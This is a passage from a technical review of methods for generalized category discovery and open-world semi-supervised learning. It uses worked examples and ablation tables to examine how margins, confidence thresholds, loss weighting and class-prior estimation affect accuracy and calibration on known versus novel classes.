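| Fixed at 0.3 | 62.4% | 35.7% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| Adaptive | 66.9% | 43.0% |

Raising the fixed margin from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers accuracy on known classes and raises it on novel ones, but the adaptive margin is more accurate on both than any fixed value. With no margin, accuracy is lower even on known classes. Known-class accuracy fell again near the end of training, which the paper attributes partly to noisy pseudo-labels. Varying the strength $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 1.4 changed neither accuracy by more than a point.

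The margin helped most on data much like the biologists' cells. ORCA learned to identify 50 types of mouse cell, half of them novel, in tissues that differed from the labelled ones. Accuracy on novel types was 35.1% without a margin, 48.6% with a fixed one and 65.2% with the adaptive one, while accuracy on known types stayed at about 90%. ORCA started from random weights on this dataset, but from a network pretrained without labels on the photographs. That may explain why the head start of the known classes lowered accuracy on novel types more here.

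Cao and colleagues want the bonus to be nearly zero by the end of training, which requires an average confidence near 1. But ORCA classifies only 48.1% of the unlabelled CIFAR-100 images correctly, so the bonus can disappear on this dataset only if the model becomes badly overconfident. A calibrated model with that accuracy would have an average uncertainty of 0.52, and the bonus would still add 5.2 to the true logit.

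### A different margin for each class

ORCA uses the same bonus for every known class, although a model learns some of them faster than others. Learning Pace Synchronization (LPS), the 2023 method of Ye and colleagues, gives each class $j$ its own bonus:

$$b_j=C\cdot\text{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,U)\cdot\frac{\hat\pi_j}{\max_k\hat\pi_k},\qquad C=10 .$$

LPS estimates the class shares $\hat\pi$ from its predictions on labelled images and on unlabelled images that pass a confidence threshold. $U$ gives every class an equal share. Suppose the estimated shares are 0.4 for cat, 0.3 for bird, 0.2 for frog and 0.1 for dog. The divergence is 0.106, so the bonuses are 1.06, 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27. For an image with a confidence of 0.60 in its correct class, the push falls from 0.40 to 0.19 if the class is cat, but only to 0.34 if it is dog. LPS applies the bonus to pseudo-labels as well as labels, so it can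 also reduce the push towards a novel class that is predicted for too many images.

The method assumes equal class sizes in two places, $U$ and a separate entropy term. If the real class shares are 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, even a perfect classifier still has a bonus of 2.8 on the largest class and 0.25 on the smallest. Ye and colleagues leave other class distributions to future work.

Both papers removed the margin and the equal-size term separately on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy on known classes first.

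| Version | ORCA | LPS |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.9%, 43.0% | 64.5%, 49.9% |
| Without the margin | 55.2%, 32.0% | 67.1%, 46.2% |
| Without the equal-size term | 63.6%, 25.9% | 73.4%, 28.8% |

In both methods, removing the equal-size term lowers performance on novel classes more than removing the margin does. The difference is especially large in LPS, where the term adds 21.1 points and the margin adds 3.7. The margin in LPS also lowers performance on known classes by 2.6 points.

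LPS beats ORCA by 6.9 points on novel classes, but it would still be 3.2 points ahead without any margin, because it also groups images by training on many pairs at once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that separate margins work better than a single one. To test that directly, one could train LPS with ORCA's single margin in place of its own.

Later comparisons depend on how much of the network a method trains. Both results above come from networks whose early layers were frozen after pretraining. When Ye and colleagues unfroze those layers, accuracy on novel classes rose to 55.5% for LPS but stayed about the same for ORCA, at 42.5%.

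### Lower thresholds for novel predictions

A margin reduces the influence of labels, but novel classes also need usable pseudo-labels. LPS therefore accepts a prediction of a known class only at a confidence of at least 0.95, while its threshold for novel classes rises from 0.4 to 0.8 during training. The final value of the novel-class threshold matters little on CIFAR-100. As it was raised from 0.70 to 0.90, accuracy on novel classes stayed between 48.0% and 49.9%, and accuracy on known classes rose from 62.9% to 65.2%.

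OwMatch computes its thresholds from the model's current confidence. Niu and colleagues start with the group averages $\eta$ introduced earlier and add an average $\zeta_c$ for each predicted class. The threshold for a class $c$ in group $\mathcal C$ is

$$\tau(c)=\frac{\zeta_c}{\max_{k\in\mathcal C}\zeta_k}\;\eta(\mathcal C).$$

Here is an invented example with one class from each group.

| | Cat (known) | Frog (novel) |
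|---|---|---|
| Average confidence for the class | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Highest class average in its group | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Average confidence for the group | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Threshold | 0.79 | 0.40 |

OwMatch would keep a frog prediction with a confidence of 0.45 but reject a cat prediction with 0.75. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would do the opposite.

The formula never sets a class's threshold above that class's average confidence, because a group average can't exceed the highest class average in the group. OwMatch therefore always keeps a sizeable share of every class's predictions, typically about half or more, however unreliable they are. If the frog predictions are calibrated, those with 0.45 confidence are wrong more often than right. Novel classes get more training signal, but their pseudo-labels are noisier.

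The results on CIFAR-100 suggest that a well-chosen constant works almost as well.

| Threshold | Known classes | Novel classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.7 | 80.1% | 59.4% | 69.6% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 79.8% | 63.9% | 71.7% |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 80.2% | 62.8% | 71.3% |
| Self-adaptive | 81.0% | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| OwMatch | 80.1% | 63.9% | 71.9% |

The self-adaptive threshold comes from ordinary semi-supervised learning and doesn't separate known classes from novel ones. OwMatch's threshold beats it by 3.4 points on novel classes but only equals the fixed threshold of 0.8. OwMatch's threshold is more practical than the fixed one because it doesn't require finding the 0.8, which would be hard without labels for novel classes.

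In the paper's main ablation, the new thresholds add 4.5 points on the novel classes of CIFAR-100. This makes them look stronger than a comparison with a better fixed threshold would, because the version without them has the same accuracies as the fixed threshold of 0.7, the weakest of the three constants. In the same ablation, the new thresholds raise novel accuracy by 0.4 points on Tiny ImageNet and lower it by 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

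OwMatch also keeps a class prior, in the form of quotas, and its main experiments use the true prior. The quotas cover the labelled and unlabelled images together, and the labelled images keep their true labels. This avoids a mismatch on CIFAR-10, where equal quotas would not fit the unlabelled images alone because novel images outnumber known ones. Including the labelled images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10's novel classes from 90.2% to 96.4% and lowered it on the known classes from 96.5% to 95.4%.

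### Weights that change during training

A threshold either keeps an image or discards it. The deepfake method that Zheng and colleagues posted in December 2025 instead gives every image a weight in the loss that makes two altered copies agree:

$$w=(1-t)\,\rho+t\,(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the confidence and $t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. An image with a confidence of 0.95 starts with a weight of 0.95 and ends with 0.05, while one with a confidence of 0.40 goes from 0.40 to 0.60. Halfway through, every image has a weight of 0.5. The idea is to learn first from the more reliable images, most of them known, and later from the uncertain ones, most of them novel.

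The $\rho$ in this formula is the confidence after sharpening, which raises the probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them. A prediction split 60 to 40 between two classes then counts as 98% confident. In the late phase, the extra weight therefore goes mainly to images on which two or more outputs are nearly tied, and a novel image that the model assigns to a known class with moderate confidence gets hardly any weight.

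After five passes through the data, the method also starts selecting hard pseudo-labels. It requires a confidence of 0.9 for known predictions. For novel predictions, it multiplies this threshold by $\bar\rho_{\text{novel}}/\bar\rho_{\text{known}}$, the ratio of average confidence in novel predictions to average confidence in known ones. In the earlier worked case with 100 known and 100 novel images, average confidence was 0.63 for novel predictions and 0.89 for known ones, so the novel threshold would be 0.64. The 50 correct novel predictions averaged 0.64, so perhaps half of them would pass. The 40 novel images assigned to known classes averaged 0.80, so most would fail the 0.9 threshold for known predictions.

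A lower threshold for novel predictions gives equally reliable pseudo-labels only if those predictions are more accurate than their confidence implies. This was true in the worked case, where the novel predictions were underconfident. If they had been overconfident, the lower threshold would mainly have admitted more mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues tested the parts on a split of their benchmark with 19 known and 22 novel classes.

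| Training | Known | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and a term against collapse | 95.6% | 33.2% |
| The same, plus the weighted loss | 98.3% | 66.0% |
| Full method | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Full method, fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of weights | 97.9% | 72.0% |
| Full method, same 0.9 threshold for both groups | 97.7% | 72.9% |

The paper attributes the 32.8-point rise between the first two rows to the weighting. Most of that rise probably comes from training on unlabelled images at all, since replacing the weights with an ordinary threshold in the full method lowered the score by only 4.5 points. The lower threshold for novel predictions added 3.6 points. Both techniques help, but only about as much as the better techniques for photographs.

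The term against collapse, which serves the same purpose as ORCA's equal prior, remains in the loss throughout.

On the same split, the full method beat CPL by 12.2 points on novel classes. The lead was only 3.9 points when all fully synthetic and diffusion-generated faces were novel, which is closer to what happens when a new technology arrives. LPS and OwMatch both scored 61.2% on the novel classes of the first split, below CPL's 64.3%, so techniques that work on everyday photographs don't necessarily work on traces of forgery.

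### Raising confidence class by class

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery via Reciprocal Learning and Class-Wise Distribution Regularization*, try to raise confidence directly. For each class $k$, they average the predictions in a batch, weighting each image by the probability it gives to $k$:

$$m_k=\frac{\sum_i p_{i,k}\,p_i}{\sum_i p_{i,k}},\qquad L_k=1-\langle m_k,m_k'\rangle .$$

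The second average, $m_k'$, comes from differently altered copies of the same images. The loss is zero only when both averages put all their probability on the same class. Every class has its own loss term, however few images the model assigns to it, so Liu and colleagues expect the loss to counter a preference for known classes.

The formula doesn't guarantee this. With identical copies and two outputs, the loss pushes $m_k$ towards whichever class already has the larger share of it, and that class need not be $k$. Take the four images from the previous section, to which the classifier gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the known output. The average for the novel class is

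$$m_{\text{novel}}=(0.1\times0.9+0.2\times0.8+0.3\times0.7+0.4\times0.6,\;\dots)=(0.70,\,0.30),$$

so it leans towards the known class. Differentiating the sum of the two losses shows that all four images move further towards the known output. If every image ended up there with certainty, both losses would approach zero. A novel output benefits only once most of its probability comes from images on which it leads.

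Something else must keep the novel outputs in use, and SimGCD's entropy term, which remains in the loss, can do that. With this term in place, adding the technique to the paper's version of SimGCD raised accuracy on CUB from 57.7% to 63.0% for novel species and from 70.8% to 71.1% for known ones. The model also assigned more images to novel classes.

The full method combines the regulariser with an auxiliary classifier that has outputs for known classes only. This classifier trains on the images that the main classifier classifies as known, and passes its predictions back. This protects distinctions among known classes but makes the main classifier more likely to choose those classes. Liu and colleagues measure how well the main classifier distinguishes known classes by testing it on images of those classes and allowing it to choose only known outputs. On CUB, this restriction raises the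 accuracy of their version of SimGCD from 70.8% to 83.9%, so competition from novel outputs accounts for a large part of its errors on known species. Without this restriction, the full method reaches 79.1% on known species and 65.4% on novel ones.

The gain evidently depends more on which images the classifier becomes more confident about, and in which classes, than on its average confidence. Liu and colleagues also tried minimising the entropy of each prediction, which raises confidence too, but this substantially reduced accuracy in both known and novel classes on CIFAR-100 and CUB. Maximising the agreement between two copies of each image improved accuracy overall but widened the gap between known and novel classes.

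### Better calibration or only a smaller gap?

When a classifier is overconfident on novel classes, raising its confidence on them improves calibration only if its accuracy on them rises by more. Two hypothetical outcomes of further training in the worked case, both with confidence on known images staying at 0.92, show how the visible gap in confidence between known and novel images can mislead.

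| | Novel confidence | Novel accuracy | Confidence gap | Novel calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.22 | +0.20 |
| Mostly accuracy improves | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mostly confidence improves | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.02 | +0.35 |

The last row has the worst calibration, but a plot of the two confidence distributions would make it look like the best result because its confidence gap is the smallest.

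Class-wise regularisation can make a classifier overconfident, because its loss is lowest when every prediction has a confidence of 1. If the complete method kept its accuracies on CUB but made every prediction with full confidence, it would be overconfident by 20.9 points on known species and 34.6 on novel ones. The confidence gap would be zero, but the calibration gap would be −13.7 points. Other loss terms may keep confidence well below 1, but the regulariser itself does not tie confidence to accuracy.

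The deepfake method raises the same doubt. Zheng and colleagues want to close the confidence gap steadily, but in the main ablation their classifier is still 21.5 points more accurate on known classes than on novel ones. A calibrated version should still show a confidence gap of that size. Given the gain in novel-class accuracy over CPL, confidence in novel classes could rise by 12.2 points without increasing the calibration error. It is unclear whether it rose by more, because nobody seems to have reported separate calibration errors for known and novel classes for any of these training methods.

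Margins can also close the gap by lowering confidence in known classes. Suppose the classifier is trained on the ten indistinguishable photographs from earlier, seven labelled cat and three labelled dog. If the loss adds 2 to the correct class's score, confidence in cat settles at 0.62 instead of 0.70. This makes the classifier underconfident, but it could help one that was overconfident for other reasons.

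Relaxed thresholds and margins can still improve the features and pseudo-labels, and so the accuracy, even if the final probabilities are poorly calibrated. But anyone who needs those probabilities should measure calibration after training, using stand-ins for novel classes, and expect to correct it.

### Protecting the known classes

Guo, Song and Wang start from the opposite observation, that SimGCD was more confident in novel classes and lost accuracy on known ones during training. Their method adds a second classifier, the debiased head, to the shared network and trains the whole with three extra losses:

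- The first pulls each prediction towards the average prediction of the image's nearest neighbours. The debiased head's features determine which images count as neighbours.
- The second mixes the logits of the two classifiers in random proportions and uses the mixture to compare images with one another.
- The third trains the debiased head on its own pseudo-labels when their confidence is at least 0.95.

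The neighbour loss can moderate an overconfident prediction. If an image has a 0.95 probability for a novel class but its neighbours average only 0.60, the loss lowers the prediction, as it would for a known class. None of the three formulas distinguishes known classes from novel ones or measures the confidence gap, so any protection of the known classes is indirect. The third loss tends to raise the debiased head's confidence.

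The ablation on CUB adds the losses to SimGCD one at a time.

| Training | Known species | Novel species |
|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 65.6% | 57.7% |
| Plus neighbour loss | 66.8% | 60.5% |
| Plus mixed-logit loss | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Plus pseudo-label loss | 68.4% | 62.1% |

Accuracy rises on both groups at every step, but novel species gain 4.4 points and known ones only 2.8, so the method improves accuracy generally more than it protects known classes in particular. Guo, Song and Wang add their losses to those of the method they build on, so SimGCD keeps its entropy term, which may contribute to the drop in accuracy on known classes.

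In April 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a gradient coordinator that modifies the gradients of the host's losses but leaves the losses unchanged. It first trains a reference network on only the labelled images. During the main training, it adds $\lambda_a(z-\hat z)$ to the gradient for each labelled image, where $z$ is the image's current feature vector and $\hat z$ is the reference network's feature vector for the same image. This pulls the features of known classes back towards the reference features whenever training on unlabelled images moves them away.

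For an unlabelled image, the coordinator weakens the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along the main directions of the known classes:

$$g\;\leftarrow\;g-\lambda_p\,\tau\,gS,\qquad \tau=1-\frac{E(z)}{\bar E_{\text{labelled}}},\qquad E(z)=\frac{z^\top S z}{\|z\|^2}.$$

The matrix $S$ keeps directions in which the reference features of known classes are large and suppresses the others. $E$ measures how much of an image's feature vector lies in the directions that $S$ keeps. Suppose the average $E$ is 0.8 for labelled images, and $E$ is 0.4 for a frog and 0.76 for an unlabelled cat. Then $\tau$ is 0.5 for the frog and 0.05 for the cat. At the default strength of 0.5, the frog's gradient shrinks by 20% and the cat's by 2% along a direction that $S$ multiplies by 0.8. The reduction therefore depends on each image's features and not on the classifier's confidence.

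Each half helped SimGCD on its own, as these accuracies on known and novel classes show.

| Training | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 65.6%, 57.7% | 71.9%, 45.0% |
| Reference features only | 71.1%, 62.9% | 75.9%, 55.6% |
| Weakened gradients only | 71.1%, 62.2% | 74.6%, 49.6% |
| Both | 71.0%, 64.3% | 76.0%, 56.6% |

The half meant to protect known classes helped novel classes more than the half designed for novel classes did, especially on Stanford Cars. This fits ORCA's finding that features learned from labels help with both groups. It also suggests that the way labels influence the features is less harmful than the paper's account of "gradient entanglement" implies. Standard Hungarian matching overstates novel accuracy on Stanford Cars, sometimes by more than ten points, so part of the gain there might disappear if the known outputs stayed assigned to their known classes.

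Across four host methods and five datasets, the average gain was 4.3 points on novel classes and 1.2 on known ones, but some combinations of method and dataset got worse. With SelEx, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 87.9% on the novel species of CUB but fell from 76.3% to 69.7% on the novel classes of CIFAR-100. When Zheng and colleagues gave every unlabelled image the same correction instead of adapting it to each image, SelEx lost an average of 4.7 points on the known classes of three fine-grained datasets. The coordinator adds no assumption about class sizes, but SimGCD's entropy term remains.

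### How many novel pseudo-labels to use

Margins, weights and thresholds all change the balance between known and novel training signals, but they usually change several other things too. An experiment in *SECOS* comes closer to isolating that balance by varying the share of novel images in training. Its pseudo-labels come from a frozen CLIP model that compares images with the names of all candidate classes, including the novel ones. Because the frozen model doesn't learn from the classifier's mistakes, the self-reinforcing loop can't affect these pseudo-labels.

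*SECOS* takes the images that CLIP assigns to each novel class, ranks them by confidence and keeps the top $\phi$ percent. Because it ranks images within each class, uniformly lower confidence in novel images does not affect which ones it keeps, whereas a fixed threshold would remove many of them. The default $\phi$ gives roughly as many novel pseudo-labels as there are labelled images. If half the classes are known, all classes are the same size and half the images in each known class are labelled, the novel classes contain twice as many images as the labelled set, so $\phi$ should be about 50.

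In that experiment, a larger $\phi$ raised accuracy on novel classes and gradually lowered it on known ones. Overall accuracy changed little once novel pseudo-labels outnumbered the labelled images, so beyond that point the choice of $\phi$ mostly determines which group benefits.

*SECOS* trains the classifier on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images with ordinary cross-entropy and no penalty for unequal class sizes. It doesn't need this penalty because the frozen model already links each output to a named class, which prevents collapse. The biologists couldn't copy this for cell types that nobody has named. They could still rank predictions within each class, but the rankings would have to come from the classifier they are training, and its early preference for known types would affect which cells reach the novel lists.

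## Estimating class proportions and training to match them

Training towards equal class sizes is convenient because it requires no measurement. The alternative is to estimate the real class proportions and train towards those. Since the labels cover only known classes, the first step is to estimate what share of the unlabelled data belongs to known classes.

### What labelled known examples can reveal

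Suppose half of the biologists' labelled cells are large and half are small, while 30% of the unlabelled cells are large and 70% are small. If cells of known types have the same mix of sizes in both sets, they can make up at most 60% of the unlabelled cells, because a 60% share already accounts for every large cell. Any smaller share, down to 0%, also fits the data. For example, if known types make up 20%, they supply a third of the large cells, and novel types can supply the rest if a quarter of novel cells are large. Collecting more cells wouldn't narrow the range.

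An extra assumption, such as that no novel cell is large, can determine the known share, which is then 0.30/0.50 = 60%. If 5% of novel cells are large, the true share is 55.6%, so the estimate is slightly too high. Novel inputs in the region assumed to contain only known classes always raise the estimate. The 60.4% limit in the section on class proportions came from the same calculation, using everything the classifier assigned to known classes as the region. A smaller region with fewer novel inputs gives a tighter limit.

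*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) works out the conditions for several known classes at once. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data come from different sources. The frequencies of the known classes may differ between the two, but inputs within each known class must follow the same distribution in both. It treats all novel classes as a single class.

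They prove that the data can determine the proportions only if some region contains no novel inputs and still allows the known classes to be told apart. That isn't sufficient, because two such regions may exist and imply different proportions. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

- Each known class has a region of its own, free of novel inputs and of other known classes.
- Novel inputs never fall where known inputs do, and no known class's distribution is a combination of the others'.

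A frog that looks like a bird violates the second condition but not necessarily the first, which requires only that some birds look like nothing else.

### Estimating the novel share under open-set label shift

A direct approach is to estimate each known class's share separately and assign the remainder to the novel class. Each estimate tends to be a little too high, for the reason above, and the errors add up. With 80 known classes, an average excess of 0.3 percentage points would lower the novel class's estimated share by 24 percentage points.

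Garg and colleagues propose a method called PULSE, which avoids most of this accumulation:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. For each known class, find a confidence level above which nearly all inputs belong to that class. Estimate the class's share by comparing how often unlabelled and labelled inputs reach that level.
3. Keep only the ratios between these estimates, and resample the labelled data so that the known classes have the same relative sizes as in the unlabelled data.
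4. Train a second classifier to tell the resampled data from the unlabelled data, and estimate the novel share from its scores. During this training, leave out the unlabelled inputs that look most like known ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to call them novel.

Keeping only the ratios between the known classes' estimated shares corrects for overestimating them all by the same factor. For example, if true shares of 0.20 and 0.10 are estimated as 0.22 and 0.11, the ratio is still 2 to 1.

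The table gives the absolute error in the estimated novel share, in percentage points. The middle column comes from a single comparison of labelled with unlabelled data that ignores changes among the known classes.

| Dataset | Separate estimates | Single comparison | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 33.1 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.8 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 39.4 | 13.5 | 5.4 |
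| Newsgroup posts | 37.3 | 17.6 | 6.1 |
| Mouse cells | 30.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Breast tumours | 5.9 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Skin diseases | 31.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE has the smallest error on every dataset except CIFAR-100, and its average error is about 5 points. The mouse cell dataset is the closest to the biologists' case. Its true novel share was 64%, so an estimate that was off by 5.8 points would still be useful to them.

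These tests are easier than new tissue would be. The researchers made each benchmark by randomly splitting one dataset, so the inputs in a known class followed the same distribution in the labelled and unlabelled data. A known cell type may look different in another tissue, and its unusual cells could then be classified as novel. PULSE also groups all novel cells into one class, so the biologists can use it to estimate how many cells are new but not how many new types there are.

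### From the labelling fraction to the known share

In category discovery, the labelled and unlabelled images usually come from one collection. The known share then depends on a single unknown number, the fraction $\rho$ of known-class images that have labels. If there are $N_l$ labelled images, the collection contains $N_l/\rho$ known images in total, and those without labels make up

$$p_{\text{known}}=\frac{(1-\rho)N_l}{\rho N_u}$$

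of the $N_u$ unlabelled images. In Herbarium 19, half of the known specimens have labels, so the formula gives the 35.0% reported earlier (8,870/25,356 = 0.350).

This formula works even when class sizes differ, whereas the one in the first section assumes they are equal. The earlier formula would still have given 0.324, which is nearly right because known species are on average about as common as novel ones.

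Benchmark designers choose $\rho$, so they know it. The biologists don't, because they can't say what fraction of the known cells they labelled without knowing how many known cells there are. Wang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced semantics-preserving evaluation, estimate $\rho$ with an existing method called TIcE. If every known image had the same chance of getting a label, then in any subset $A$ of the images

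$$\Pr(\text{labelled}\mid A)=\rho\,\Pr(\text{known}\mid A)\le\rho .$$

If 45% of the images in a subset have labels, $\rho$ is therefore at least about 0.45. TIcE uses decision trees to search for subsets with a high labelled fraction, subtracts an allowance for chance from each fraction, and takes the highest result as its estimate of $\rho$.

If people labelled the clearest photographs first, subsets of clear photographs would have too many labels, so the estimated known share would be too low. If every subset contains some novel images, the estimate of $\rho$ is too low, which makes the estimated known share too high.

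On Herbarium 19, TIcE estimated $\rho$ at 0.36 instead of 0.50, which gives a known share of 0.63 instead of 0.35. Assuming equal class sizes would have been far more accurate. The error probably arises partly because many plant species look alike, so few subsets contain only known ones. The deduction for chance also contributes, since it can reach 0.10 for a subset of 1,000 images and is larger for smaller subsets.

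### Conditional self-labelling

The known share doesn't determine how many images belong to each class. OwMatch uses a full class prior for this. As mentioned earlier, its quotas cover labelled and unlabelled images together, and labelled images keep their true labels. If $\pi_k$ is the prior for class $k$, $q_i$ the pseudo-label of image $i$ and $y_i$ its true label, these two conditions are

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_{i,k}=N\pi_k\quad\text{for every class},\qquad q_i=y_i\quad\text{for every labelled image}.$$

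Subtracting the $N_{l,k}$ labelled images of class $k$ leaves that class a share of $(N\pi_k-N_{l,k})/N_u$ among the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, each class has a quota of 5,000 images. For each known class, 2,500 of these are already labelled, so the unlabelled images get 2,500 pseudo-labels for each known class and 5,000 for each novel one, which are the correct counts.

Niu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average over random draws of the data, it equals the true share of each class among the unlabelled images. They compare it with unconditional quotas, which apply the overall prior to the unlabelled images alone, using the expected chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual counts. On the CIFAR-10 split, their formulas give about 4,690 for the unconditional quotas and 4 for the conditional ones.

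The proof assumes that the overall prior is correct. Neither estimate uses the contents of the images, so the theorem is about subtracting labelled counts from known totals, not whether the right images get the pseudo-labels. The subtraction also magnifies errors in the prior. On CIFAR-10, an error of 3 percentage points in $\pi_k$ becomes 4 points among the unlabelled images.

OwMatch also can't apply the quotas to the whole dataset at once. In a batch of 512 images from CIFAR-100, a class has a quota of about five, and the labelled images of a known class may fill it by chance. Unlabelled images of that class would then get no correct pseudo-labels. Niu and colleagues therefore include predictions from earlier batches, using a store of 1,024.

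To track the skew during training, they add up the absolute differences between predicted and true class shares. Half of this sum is the fraction of images whose predicted class would have to change for the predicted shares to match the true ones.

| Pass through the data | Distance, model's predictions | Distance, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.446 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.151 | 0.041 |
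| 50 | 0.080 | 0.022 |

The misplaced fraction falls from 22% to 4%, with four fifths of the drop in the first ten passes. The pseudo-labels are always closer to the truth than the predictions, as expected if they improve the predictions. But the misplaced fraction would also fall in any classifier that became more accurate, and the comparison doesn't include a run without quotas.

### Training without a prior

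When no prior is available, OwMatch starts by assuming equal class sizes, then repeatedly re-estimates them from the model's own predictions. The table lists accuracy on known classes first. The ratios compare the largest class with the smallest.

| Dataset | True prior | No prior |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 96.5%, 97.1% | 96.9%, 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 to 1 | 92.9%, 70.1% | 95.3%, 64.2% |
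| CIFAR-100, balanced | 80.1%, 63.9% | 82.5%, 57.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 to 1 | 76.1%, 35.2% | 73.9%, 33.9% |

Niu and colleagues emphasise that overall accuracy drops by no more than about 3 points in nearly every case. But in the first three rows, accuracy on novel classes falls by around 6 points, and a gain on known classes partly offsets this loss in the overall figure.

In the balanced rows, the starting guess of equal class sizes is correct, so updating it lowers accuracy by replacing a correct prior with the classifier's skewed predictions. If the classifier assigns too few images to novel classes, the next quotas for those classes shrink, and the pseudo-labels that were supposed to correct the skew reproduce it. Updating the prior only late in training, when the predictions are less skewed, might reduce this loss of accuracy.

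Correct quotas can't make up for having few images of a class to learn from. Even with the true prior, accuracy on the novel classes of CIFAR-10 is 27 points lower on the unbalanced data than on the balanced data.

### Fixing only the known share

A full prior is a lot to ask for when the novel classes are unknown. The region-balance loss of Wang and colleagues needs only the known share $p_K$. Write $q_K$ for the total probability that an unlabelled image gives to the known classes, and $\bar q_K$ for its average over the unlabelled images in a batch. The loss is

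$$L_{\text{RB}}=-p_K\log\bar q_K-(1-p_K)\log(1-\bar q_K),$$

which is smallest when $\bar q_K=p_K$. Differentiating it gives the combined push on an image's known outputs, apart from a factor for the batch size and temperature:

$$\frac{p_K-\bar q_K}{\bar q_K(1-\bar q_K)}\;q_K(1-q_K).$$

In the experiments, the loss ignores deviations of up to 0.05 in either direction and pulls larger ones towards the nearer edge of that range. This is sensible because the true known share would itself vary by about 0.05 between random samples of 100 unlabelled images. If the target is 0.35 and the average is 0.50, the loss pulls the average towards 0.40. It pushes a frog with a total of 0.60 on known classes by −0.10, and a bird with 0.95 by −0.02. As with the entropy term, the predictions that move most are those where the classifier is undecided.

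The loss moves probability from known outputs to novel ones but doesn't specify which novel output is right. Wang and colleagues therefore add a novel-diversity loss, which pushes the weight vectors of the novel outputs towards right angles with one another, so that different outputs respond to different features. They add both losses to those of an existing method. When that method is SimGCD, its entropy term stays in place, so training still favours equal class sizes.

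On Herbarium 19, the change is dramatic. These are the results for SimGCD with CLIP's image encoder, with the known outputs fixed to their own species:

| Accuracy | SimGCD | With both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Known species | 77.34% | 57.90% |
| Novel species | 12.63% | 43.56% |
| All images | 35.27% | 48.58% |

The classifier gets about 5,100 more novel specimens right and about 1,700 fewer known ones. Under standard Hungarian matching, however, overall accuracy rises only from 47.40% to 49.14%. SimGCD had evidently grouped many novel specimens quite well already, but had assigned the groups to known species' outputs. The new losses mostly move them to novel outputs.

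Wang and colleagues tested seven combinations of method and image encoder on four fine-grained datasets. With the known outputs fixed, accuracy on novel classes rose in 25 of the 28 cases, and the average gain across all 28 was 6.5 points. Most of that gain comes from Herbarium 19; the average on the other three datasets is 2.8 points.

Wang and colleagues also prove that reducing the two losses tightens an upper limit on how much standard matching can overstate accuracy. The limit is too loose to explain these results. On Herbarium 19, it can't be smaller than the classifier's error rate, which is still 51% with both losses, while the overstatement was only 12 points before they were added.

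### How much the known share contributes

The ablation again uses SimGCD with CLIP. It tests the two losses separately on three other datasets, but not on Herbarium 19. The table lists accuracy on known classes first.

| Training | CUB (birds) | FGVC-Aircraft | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 76.1%, 64.4% | 59.5%, 53.4% | 89.0%, 59.4% |
| Plus region-balance loss | 75.9%, 67.7% | 65.1%, 53.8% | 83.4%, 71.3% |
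| Plus novel-diversity loss | 75.8%, 70.5% | 62.4%, 58.2% | 84.3%, 71.8% |

The region-balance loss produces nearly all of the gain on novel classes for Stanford Cars, about half for CUB and almost none for FGVC-Aircraft. Standard matching had overstated SimGCD's novel accuracy most on Stanford Cars (4.7 points) and least on FGVC-Aircraft (0.2 points), so the loss seems to help most where novel images had been assigned to known outputs. If that pattern holds, the loss should account for most of the gain on Herbarium 19, where the overstatement was 25.6 points, but this is a guess because the ablation hasn't been run there.

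### Training with the wrong share

Wang and colleagues also trained the Herbarium 19 classifier with several wrong values of the known share, whose true value was 0.35. All rows except the first include both losses.

| Known share used | Known species | Novel species | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SimGCD) | 77.3% | 12.6% | 35.3% |
| 0.63 (TIcE) | 70.7% | 32.7% | 46.0% |
| 0.52 | 67.5% | 41.0% | 50.3% |
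| 0.35 (true) | 57.9% | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| 0.23 | 47.5% | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| 0.15 | 37.9% | 45.4% | 42.8% |

Every value beats plain SimGCD overall, even one that is nearly twice the truth and one that is less than half of it. The TIcE result is the most surprising because a target of 0.63 ought to favour known species. With the tolerance, the region-balance loss pushes towards novel outputs only while the average known probability is above 0.68, which is about twice the true share. So either the classifier exceeded that level for part of its training, or the improvement came from the novel-diversity loss. In the first case, the robustness to wrong values reflects how badly skewed SimGCD was on this dataset. A classifier that makes few false-known errors would gain less from a rough estimate and could easily lose accuracy.

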